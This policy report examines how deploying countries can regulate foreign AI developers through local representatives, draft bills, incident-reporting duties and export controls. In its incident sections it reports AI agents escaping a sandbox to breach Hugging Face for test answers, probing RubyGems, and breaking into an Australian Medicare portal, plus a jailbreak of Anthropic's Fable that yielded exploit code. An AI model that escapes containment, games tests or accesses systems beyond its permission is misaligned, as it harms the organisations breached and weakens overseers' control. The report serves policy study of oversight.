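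When the ministry presented its plans in September 2025, The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* identified those two companies as the ones the rule would probably affect most. 이 (2026), in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*, reported that by 7 August 2026 Anthropic was the only foreign company that had both appointed a representative and registered it with the ministry. Google had applied but still had to correct its application, and OpenAI had not finished registering. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of the year to ask about the delay.

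People in the industry gave 이 two explanations. The large companies had been talking to the ministry since before the Act applied, so they saw little urgency in naming a formal contact. Some may also have been waiting for the rules to change, because a bill introduced in May would make companies with a Korean subsidiary appoint that subsidiary first. Under either explanation, the companies were not refusing to deal with the government. But informal talks give the public no address to write to, and a company can end them at any time.

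Article 36 of the Act applies to companies without an address or office in Korea, so some of the largest developers could also argue that their Korean subsidiaries exempt them. A ministry official told 이 that the requirement depends on who actually runs the service, so a company whose foreign headquarters runs it still needs a representative. No court appears to have ruled on that reading.

Even with full registration, the ministry would probably have little to read at first, because few models are likely to meet the three conditions for Article 32.

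Other Korean authorities are now also asking foreign companies to appoint local representatives. On 18 November, the Fair Trade Commission published guidelines under a separate e-commerce law, as Lee (2026) reported in *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*. Apple, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI are among the companies that must appoint representatives by 21 January 2027, and those that don't may face an immediate investigation. These representatives will handle consumer disputes and regulators' inquiries, which is closer to what a dissatisfied customer needs than the tasks the AI law gives representatives.

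### Four bills that have not passed

Kenya, Brazil, Nigeria and Chile have drafted laws that would impose duties on AI providers, including foreign ones that offer AI in those countries. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the four laws was in force when their research ended on 30 July 2026.

| Country | Draft | What it would require or create | Position on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Artificial Intelligence Bill, February 2026 | Risk assessment, including before release; accredited AI auditors; an AI commissioner with enforcement powers | In committee |
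| Brazil | Bill 2338 of 2023 | Risk assessment, evaluation and incident reporting | In committee, more than three years after its introduction |
| Nigeria | National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, November 2025 | Risk assessment; accredited AI auditors; a yearly government report on compliance | In committee |
| Chile | AI systems bill, May 2024 | Risk assessment; four evaluation duties for providers and deployers; outright bans on some uses | Before the legislature, without the new government's support |

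Schwab and colleagues describe the Brazilian, Chilean, Nigerian and Kenyan texts as the only ones outside the EU that would combine binding duties on evaluation, risk assessment and incident reporting. Their data support this only for Brazil, since they found no reporting duty in the Chilean or Nigerian bill, and Kenya's single reporting provision is a commitment in its national strategy. The bills also differ in who would see a company's risk assessment. The Nigerian and Chilean bills would not require the company to send it to any authority.

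Brazil's Senate approved the country's AI bill in December 2024, and the bill is now in committee in the lower house. The Senate's version allows fines of up to 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation, but caps a company's fine at 2 per cent of its group's revenue in Brazil. The 50 million reais maximum is hundreds of times Korea's, though a developer with few paying customers in Brazil would owe much less.

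Chile's bill probably has the worst prospects. Two Chilean experts told the researchers they didn't expect it to go any further in its present form. One said universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed the government's revised text, which closely followed the EU's AI Act.

Three of these four countries are in the lower half of the study's ranking of national weight in AI, yet their drafts are among the most demanding. Perhaps governments with a small AI industry have less to lose by regulating it. Strict duties are also easier to draft than to pass, and none of the four countries has yet had to enforce its bill against an American company.

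The Nairobi firm's obligations would depend largely on how Kenya's final law defined a provider. Schwab and colleagues found that rules outside the EU often leave it unclear whether they cover the model, the system or both. If Kenya's law left this open, the commissioner would probably start with the Nairobi firm because it is local. The firm would then have to assess risks that arose in training it never saw, while the developer changed nothing.

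### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Vietnam, like Korea, has a general AI law in force. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and the law has applied since 1 March 2026 to both Vietnamese and foreign organisations active in AI in Vietnam. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a contact point in the country. If the system must be certified before use, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

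Whether Vietnam requires a foreign company to have a contact point depends on how its AI system is used, so a small company with one medical product can need one while a much larger developer of general models may not. By contrast, Korea's rule can apply to the large developer but not to the small company. Systems already in use in Vietnam in health care, education and finance have until September 2027 to comply, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly Vietnam will treat foreign companies.

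Kazakhstan's AI law has applied since January 2026. It bans some uses, requires labels on synthetic content and makes owners and operators of AI systems manage the systems' risks. The law is less clear about what a developer must do if it has no presence in Kazakhstan and only supplies the underlying model.

### Through the bank to the developer

A government can also regulate a foreign developer's customers instead of the developer itself. Financial supervisors do this most often. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note to the financial institutions it licenses. One provision calls for qualified external reviewers to check the cybersecurity of the institutions' outside AI providers every year.

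Suppose a bank in Abu Dhabi uses a local software firm's chatbot, which runs on an American developer's model. The central bank asks the bank for the review. The bank asks the software firm, which asks the developer, and the developer sends the security certificate it gives all its customers. The regulator's request has led the developer to respond, although nobody outside the Emirates has a new legal duty.

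This route is quick because it needs no new law, and regulators can enforce it through licensing. The guidance note is not formally binding, but an expert who reviewed the study's findings on the Emirates said it works like binding law because a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Schwab and colleagues found five such documents for the financial sector, from the Emirates, Britain, Israel, South Korea and India. Together they contain only 21 provisions, but 15 come from bodies with powers to enforce them. Those 15 make up more than a quarter of all the recommendations in the study that come from such bodies. India's document cannot be enforced because it is only a committee's report.

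This route also reaches companies other than banks. According to a Chilean expert, the national consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

However, the questions tend not to cover the model itself. Of the 97 provisions that Schwab and colleagues found in sector-specific rules, only four call for an evaluation of the GPAI model, and none is enforceable. A supervisor can order a bank to question the developer, but if the developer declines to answer, the bank can only accept that or find another supplier. Supervisors also ask about the dangers they already oversee, so they may never ask about a model failure that involves no fraud, data leak or interruption of service.

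The EU has extended this approach to suppliers through its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which lets European financial supervisors designate a technology company as critical and oversee it directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 has developing AI models as its main business. The supervisors can ask a cloud company about outages and security, but the law gives them no particular reason to ask how a model was trained.

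Kenya could do something similar for health care. The authority that licenses clinics could require each clinic to keep a short file on any AI tool that affects treatment, with the tool's error rates in Swahili and English and the developer's list of known failures. The Nairobi firm could supply the error rates from its own tests, but it would have to write to the developer for the list of failures. A letter that mentioned 300 licensed clinics would probably get more attention than one from a small software company, but the developer could still decline to answer.

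### Fining a company that isn't there

Suppose Kenya passes its bill, and a Californian developer with no office in Kenya ignores an order to hand over a risk assessment. The commissioner can impose a fine, and a Kenyan court can confirm it, but the fine would be hard to collect abroad. California's law on foreign money judgments excludes fines and other penalties, and courts in most countries also refuse to collect penalties for a foreign government. Unless the developer has property in Kenya or customers there who owe it money, it can leave the fine unpaid.

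A representative solves only part of this problem. It gives the regulator somewhere to deliver an order and prevents the developer from claiming that it didn't know about the order. But the representative may be a law firm that holds none of the developer's assets. Korea's privacy regulator found 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had a Korean subsidiary but appointed a law firm or another separate company as their representative. The amended privacy law now requires such companies to appoint the subsidiary, which has staff, contracts and perhaps a bank account in Korea.

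Compensation can be easier to enforce abroad than a fine. If a Kenyan court awarded damages to the family of an injured child, the family could ask a Californian court to enforce the judgment, because damages are not a penalty. The developer would probably object that the Kenyan court had no power over it because it only sold access to a software firm and never did business with Kenyan patients. The family might lose on that point, and the case would be expensive. To enforce the judgment in China, where several developers of open-weight models are based, the family would normally need a treaty or evidence that Kenyan courts enforce Chinese judgments.

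Open-weight models are harder still to regulate in this way, because the developer is running no service that a ministry could suspend.

Regulators therefore often act against the customers, whom they can reach. The EU's law on financial technology, for example, bars European banks from using a designated supplier from outside the EU if it has not set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of designation. The supplier must open a subsidiary or lose those customers, and no foreign court is involved. Kenya could write the same rule for its public clinics. But if the developer decided that an office in Kenya was not worthwhile, it could leave with little loss, and the clinics would no longer have the tool.

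## How news of an AI incident reaches the country affected

A government that cannot collect a fine from a foreign developer may still want the developer to tell it when a model fails. The AI incident reporting laws in the EU, California and New York do not clearly require developers to warn foreign governments or customers. After three incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026, the first news came from the victim, independent researchers and an email to a public inbox.

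### The path of a warning

Suppose the developer of the Nairobi firm's closed model updates it, and the new version sometimes ignores negation in Swahili. It reads "hapumui vizuri" (is not breathing well) as "is breathing well". A hospital in Dar es Salaam, which uses the same model in a different product, notices the mistake and tells its software supplier. The supplier tells the developer, which reproduces the fault, decides how serious it is, and then tells the Nairobi firm. The firm tells its clinics.

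If each of these five steps takes three days, the clinics hear about the fault after 15 days. Suppose they see 50 emergencies a day and the fault makes the assistant miss an extra 4 per cent of them. The assistant would miss two more emergencies a day, or 30 before the warning arrives. If each step took one day, it would miss 10 more.

The warning can also stop at any step. The hospital may blame a nurse, the supplier may fix its own product and tell nobody, or the developer may treat the fault as an ordinary error. The developer of an open-weight model has no list of customers to warn.

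### The four parts of a reporting duty

Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. They argue that authorities cannot enforce a duty in practice if any of these is missing. The EU's data protection law has all four for leaks of personal data, including a 72-hour deadline and fines.

| | Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
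|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The same | Office of Emergency Services | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
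| Consequence | Fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

When a duty has no stated deadline, a court could still decide that three months of silence was undue delay, but the AI Office would have to argue the point in each case. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that there is no point at which a company breaches such a duty.

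The Code gives its signatories two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The time runs from when the developer learns of its model's involvement. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

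New York's 72-hour reporting deadline takes effect with the rest of the law in January 2027. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* contrasts the deadline with the EU's approach. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer.

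The EU's trigger for reporting is broader, because a single death can be enough. Read literally, it could require the developer of a model with systemic risk to tell EU regulators about a child's death in Mombasa, but nobody would have to tell the Kenyan government.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality arrangements. Kenya could ask for such an arrangement, but the Commission would still choose what to share. California's office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but foreign governments are not among the listed recipients. The 24-hour rule is less clear. It applies only to events that meet California's narrow definition, and it requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, which might mean the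 Kenyan police if the danger is in Nairobi.

Customers have no right to a copy of any of these reports, but they can report incidents themselves. Signatories of the Code promise to tell downstream providers and users how to report serious incidents, and California's office must accept reports from members of the public. The Nairobi firm could try both routes, but neither the signatory nor the office would have to reply.

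Chinese developers may have to report incidents at home. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. But a report to Beijing about an open-weight model would not automatically reach a Kenyan clinic that runs it.

### What deploying countries have written themselves

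Schwab and colleagues found 27 "operative" provisions on incident reporting in the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none. France and Germany have only the duties in EU law, so ten of the twenty have no reporting duty of their own.

The term "operative" fits some of the 27 only loosely. Six only commit an authority to build a reporting system or write rules later, as Kenya's strategy does. Only six of the 27 set a deadline in hours or days, and 19 state no consequence for failing to report.

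Of the nine provisions that address AI providers, three are binding and in force, all in the EU's AI Act: Article 55(1)(c), Article 73 on high-risk systems, and Article 75(1a), under which some reports about systems go straight to the AI Office. In the other jurisdictions studied, no provider has a binding duty to report a serious AI incident. The study excludes China and the United States, so it does not cover California's law.

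If the Nairobi firm sells the assistant in Malta, then once the high-risk rules apply, Article 73 will require it to report a death to the Maltese authorities within ten days and most other serious incidents within 15. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the penalties for not reporting can include fines and withdrawal of the product. The small firm would have a fixed legal deadline, while the developer of the model inside its product would only have to report "without undue delay" and keep whatever promises it had made under the Code.

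Even where reporting duties exist, nobody has to combine the reports. Schwab and colleagues found that under every provision, one organisation reports on what it controls, and that none creates a body to compare reports across developers or countries. If three hospitals in three countries each saw one strange rating in Swahili, each could reasonably treat it as a single error, but somebody who saw all three would suspect the model. Financial regulators already require firms to look for common causes in this way.

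### Reports through channels built for something else

Some countries add AI to a reporting system they already run. India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, requires organisations to report AI-assisted exploitation within six hours, a shorter deadline than any in the EU's Code or the two American laws. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so that officials can identify the cases that involved AI.

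Under South Korea's voluntary 2026 guidelines, financial companies should immediately report any AI incident that has occurred or may occur and could threaten the financial system. The guidelines are unusual in covering a danger before it causes harm, but they set no deadline in hours or days and do not apply to the AI developer. The Framework Act itself creates no reporting channel, although the ministry's draft notice for the most powerful models may partly fill that gap.

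Like the financial supervisors' questions to banks, these systems cover only the dangers they were built for, so a wrong triage rating may not trigger any of them.

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, for example, the Nairobi firm would normally have to tell the clinics within 48 hours if a fault exposed patients' notes to strangers and put the patients at real risk of harm. The clinics would have to tell the Data Commissioner within 72 hours. If the fault instead hid an emergency, the Act would not require a report.

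Cybersecurity rules have another weakness. They usually make the organisation under attack report the attack, so they work only if it notices.

### Hugging Face: the EU received a report

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. According to Arnold and Llerena, agents built on the models used a previously unknown flaw to escape. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

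- 16 July: Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems.
- 21 July: OpenAI announces that the agents were its own.
- By 9 October: The Commission has asked OpenAI for more information.

OpenAI also notified the AI Office of the breach, but firms elsewhere had to rely on public statements. If the Nairobi firm downloaded its open-weight model from Hugging Face, it would have wanted to know at once whether the agents had altered any files.

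Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report any of this. Under California's definition, only the category on deception could apply, since nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena go through its conditions:

- The model must use deception to get round its developer's controls. The agents bypassed their restrictions, but public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide it.
- This must happen outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour. The test was for hacking skills in a closed environment, so this condition is arguably met.
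- The incident must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the damage was limited.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They also object that a developer would often have to investigate before it knew whether these conditions applied, even though reports are meant to produce that information. A lower threshold would lead to more reports, but a report currently needs little more than a date and a short summary, so this would add little work.

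Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the breach but may not cover future incidents. Other lawyers rely on the Act's exclusion for research, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. OpenAI's decision to notify the AI Office doesn't settle whether it had to. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company can report an incident and still dispute its duties later.

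### RubyGems: outsiders found the incident

RubyGems is an online registry from which programmers download software packages. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes what happened there:

- May: OpenAI's agents use the registry.
- 11 September: Independent security researchers publish their findings. They say the agents targeted RubyGems and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw.
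- 16 September: OpenAI discloses other cases of misbehaviour by its models and announces an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.
- 18 September: Euractiv publishes the Commission's confirmation that OpenAI has sent no formal report about RubyGems.

The AI Office knew about the incident by then and was in contact with OpenAI. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempts to exploit flaws. If OpenAI is right, there was probably no serious incident to report.

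An attempted attack that causes no serious harm is a near miss, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the jurisdictions they studied. If they are right, it is uncertain whether the affected country will hear of such an attack. The Code defines near misses, but the developer first judges whether one seriously undermines its case that the model is safe, so the company that knows most about the event also decides whether anyone else hears of it.

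OpenAI also did not report another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. A deploying country that relied on the AI Office to pass on warnings would not have learned of either case through formal reports.

### Medicare: 83 days to the first email

In June, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in Australia. After failing to get non-public data from the country's health statistics institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the news travelled slowly, as shown by documents a minister later gave to parliament.

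| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
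| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator hear of it | 92 |

The email was fairly informative. OpenAI said that the model had run commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records or personal information, and it offered a briefing. But it sent the email to an address for the public to report weaknesses, and described the subject as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

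A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI learned of the breach on 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the Code's five days for cyberattacks on 17 August, and California's 15 days on 27 August. Even the longest of these deadlines would have brought the news two weeks earlier. None would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found the breach by reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs.

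OpenAI probably broke none of these reporting rules. New York's law was not yet in force, nobody had suffered the physical harm that most of California's categories require, and the EU's duty probably does not cover an Australian statistics portal. Australia had no law requiring an AI developer to report such an incident.

### Australia's response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response (OpenAI, *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and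 the company conceded that it had botched the matter (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*, 2026).

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government had designed its own procedures for malicious attacks, not for an AI agent that breaks in while doing research. It recommended that the government consider compulsory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

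On 10 November the Australian government announced a new AI safety regulator, for which it plans to legislate in 2027. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). "Rapidly" is no more precise than the EU's "without undue delay". To shorten a delay like the first 54 days, the law would also have to require developers to monitor what their agents do on the internet.

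The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Such an offence could make companies more reluctant to report incidents, because their own reports might lead to prosecution. India's AI guidelines instead propose a national incident database that carries no threat of penalty. A country could combine the two approaches by punishing late reports heavily and treating prompt ones as a reason for leniency.

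A small country would find parts of the Australian plan hard to copy. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where Australia would find people qualified to test models and investigate incidents. A country with fewer specialists could still adopt the reporting duty, since reading a short notice takes far less expertise than testing a model.

### Promises to share alerts

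On 9 November, the day before Australia's announcement, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The Call's signatories promise to pass warnings on, which is closer to what a deploying country needs than a duty to report to Brussels or Sacramento. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Even if OpenAI had signed it a year earlier, Australia would have struggled to show that taking 83 days broke the promise. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, so the Call leaves out two major developers and the two governments with the most power over the other developers. An alert also does little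 for a clinic if the clinic's government receives it but doesn't pass it on.

According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that incidents like the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

### What a minimal notice would contain

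A useful warning could fit on one page. The Code already calls for most of the necessary facts in signatories' reports to the AI Office, and California's form calls for a short, plain description of the incident. Arnold and Llerena add questions about delays in detection, continuing harm and remaining uncertainty. They also suggest that a law could accept a simple notice first if a full report would interfere with fixing the problem.

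| Item | Existing model for it | In the invented Swahili case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Code of Practice | The version released on 3 March |
| When the problem began and when the developer noticed | Code of Practice, Arnold and Llerena | Began on 3 March, noticed on 12 March |
| What happened | Code of Practice, SB 53 | The model sometimes ignores negation in Swahili |
| Known harm, and whether it continues | Code of Practice, Arnold and Llerena | Two delayed emergencies in one hospital; continuing |
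| What the developer has done and what users should do | Partly the Code of Practice | Return to the January version and check cases since 3 March |
| What the developer does not yet know | Arnold and Llerena | Whether related languages have the same fault |
| A named contact and the date of the next update | The Medicare case suggests the need | An engineer's telephone number; 15 March |

The developer should send the notice to every customer that uses the affected version and to one official contact in each affected country. Kenya could name its national computer incident response team, which would pass health cases to the ministry. The contact should confirm receipt, and the developer should telephone if it hears nothing within a day. For an open-weight model, the developer could post the notice on the download page and offer an email list to anyone who downloads the model.

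A detailed notice may help attackers before a fix is ready. In that case, the developer could give the official contact the technical details in confidence and tell customers only which version to stop using. Busy staff would start to ignore notices if they received too many, so it would be sensible to send them only for faults that could seriously hurt someone and that the recipient can do something about.

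The Nairobi firm could act on such a page within hours. It would switch its clinics back to the January version, search its records for visits since 3 March that contain a negated symptom, and ask clinicians to review those the assistant rated routine. Without the date and the version number, it would have to review every case or guess which ones were affected.

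## How access to a model can be withdrawn

A firm in Nairobi can return to an older version of a closed model only while the developer still offers it and may legally sell it abroad. A government that asks developers for tests, warnings or a local office therefore also has to consider that the country could lose access to the model. The developer may decide that meeting the requirements isn't worth the effort, or its own government may cut off foreign users for reasons unrelated to them, as the US government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026.

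### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon*, 2026).

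The next day, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an individual licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, 2026). The restriction covered, for example, a Canadian working in California, as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

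### What was new in law

Lutnick cited two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. A 2018 export control law allows the Commerce Department to place interim limits on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows it to tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

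The department fairly often sends the second kind of notice, an "is-informed" letter, to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that such letters are private and normally concern particular customers. The Anthropic letter instead covered every foreigner in the world.

The letter also treated use of a model through an API as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it didn't have that power. If the department's new reading is right, it could cut a foreign clinic off from any American model just by sending the developer a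 private letter.

### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The White House adviser David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and issued the order only after he refused. But a person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and no earlier warning of a security threat.

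In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and did not need review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Four members of Congress from both parties had already written to ask for the technical evidence and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

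Anthropic's best argument is that weaker models could do the same things. The company reports that several of them, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners protected very little. The government could answer that nobody knew on 12 June what else the bypass might make possible, and that a few weeks' delay would do less harm than letting a hostile intelligence service find out first. That answer would justify a short pause better than an order with no end date.

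### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. More than 100 companies and institutions, all American, regained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported.

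The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often than before. Fable sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A customer that had tested Fable in June therefore got a slightly different service in July, and would have had to check whether its requests now went to the older model.

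### What foreign customers lost

Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few careful organisations can have depended on it. The Nairobi firm, which needs months to test a model, would still have been using an older one, so it would have lost nothing. But the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were already using Fable. The EU also lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it days earlier.

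The Edge Singapore reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the ban showed the US government viewed Europe as an enemy. Her Finnish colleague Aura Salla accepted that Washington should take security seriously, but she objected to building on technology that a foreign government can switch off overnight, according to Fierce Network's *U.S. Anthropic order throws a megaton of fuel on sovereign AI fire*.

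The IAPP argued that the order was a disputed safety measure carried out with the wrong legal tool, not an attack on Europe, because Americans lost the models too. This argument is convincing for the first two weeks, but after 26 June American organisations could use Mythos again while their allies were still waiting for access.

Diplomacy did little to speed things up. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reported that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The British government denied that its prime minister had sought one, according to Miller (2026) in *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy*.

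Anthropic's contract gave customers no claim for a suspension that the law required. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government instead. The Californian company, which has employees in Canada, claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the department's powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case did not settle whether the order was legal, and the department could try to issue a similar one.

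### Release to selected partners

A developer can also restrict a model from the start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing software weaknesses before attackers can use them. The programme began with about 50 organisations, and its named partners were mostly American technology companies and banks. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

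ComplexDiscovery lists 14 of the countries, including Australia, India, Sweden and Switzerland, but none in Africa or Latin America. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Kenya has fewer than 60 million people, so even a company that runs its whole electricity grid would fall short of that figure. However, Anthropic doesn't describe the figure as a formal minimum, and it plans to include more countries.

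Some foreign authorities and banks also got access or information early (Chatham House; Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026; The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*).

| Who | What the developer gave or offered | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, by April | For testing; the institute published an evaluation |
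| British banks | Mythos Preview, planned for late April | Access through Project Glasswing |
| Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial regulators | A briefing, reportedly agreed in May | Information only |
| European Commission | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Part of a limited release |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Mythos 5, from 10 September | For testing, after months of talks; no access to the newer Mythos 5.1 |

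Organisations outside Glasswing also benefit from it. By early June its members had found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses, and when a browser company fixes one, a hospital in Mombasa gets the fix with its next update. But nobody in the programme is likely to check the billing software that a small Kenyan company wrote for that hospital.

By November, access depended less on invitations. According to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through cybersecurity and life sciences programmes, and large business customers could reach it through a security product. Organisations that want it for general work have to use Fable or another model instead.

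### Government review and models that stay inside

The American government's pre-release tests are voluntary, but Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. In late June, at the administration's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

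A review of this kind mainly makes a foreign clinic wait longer for the model. The clinic may also get a safer model, because testers can find faults before release. But the American agencies choose what to test, and they have no duty to tell Kenya what they found.

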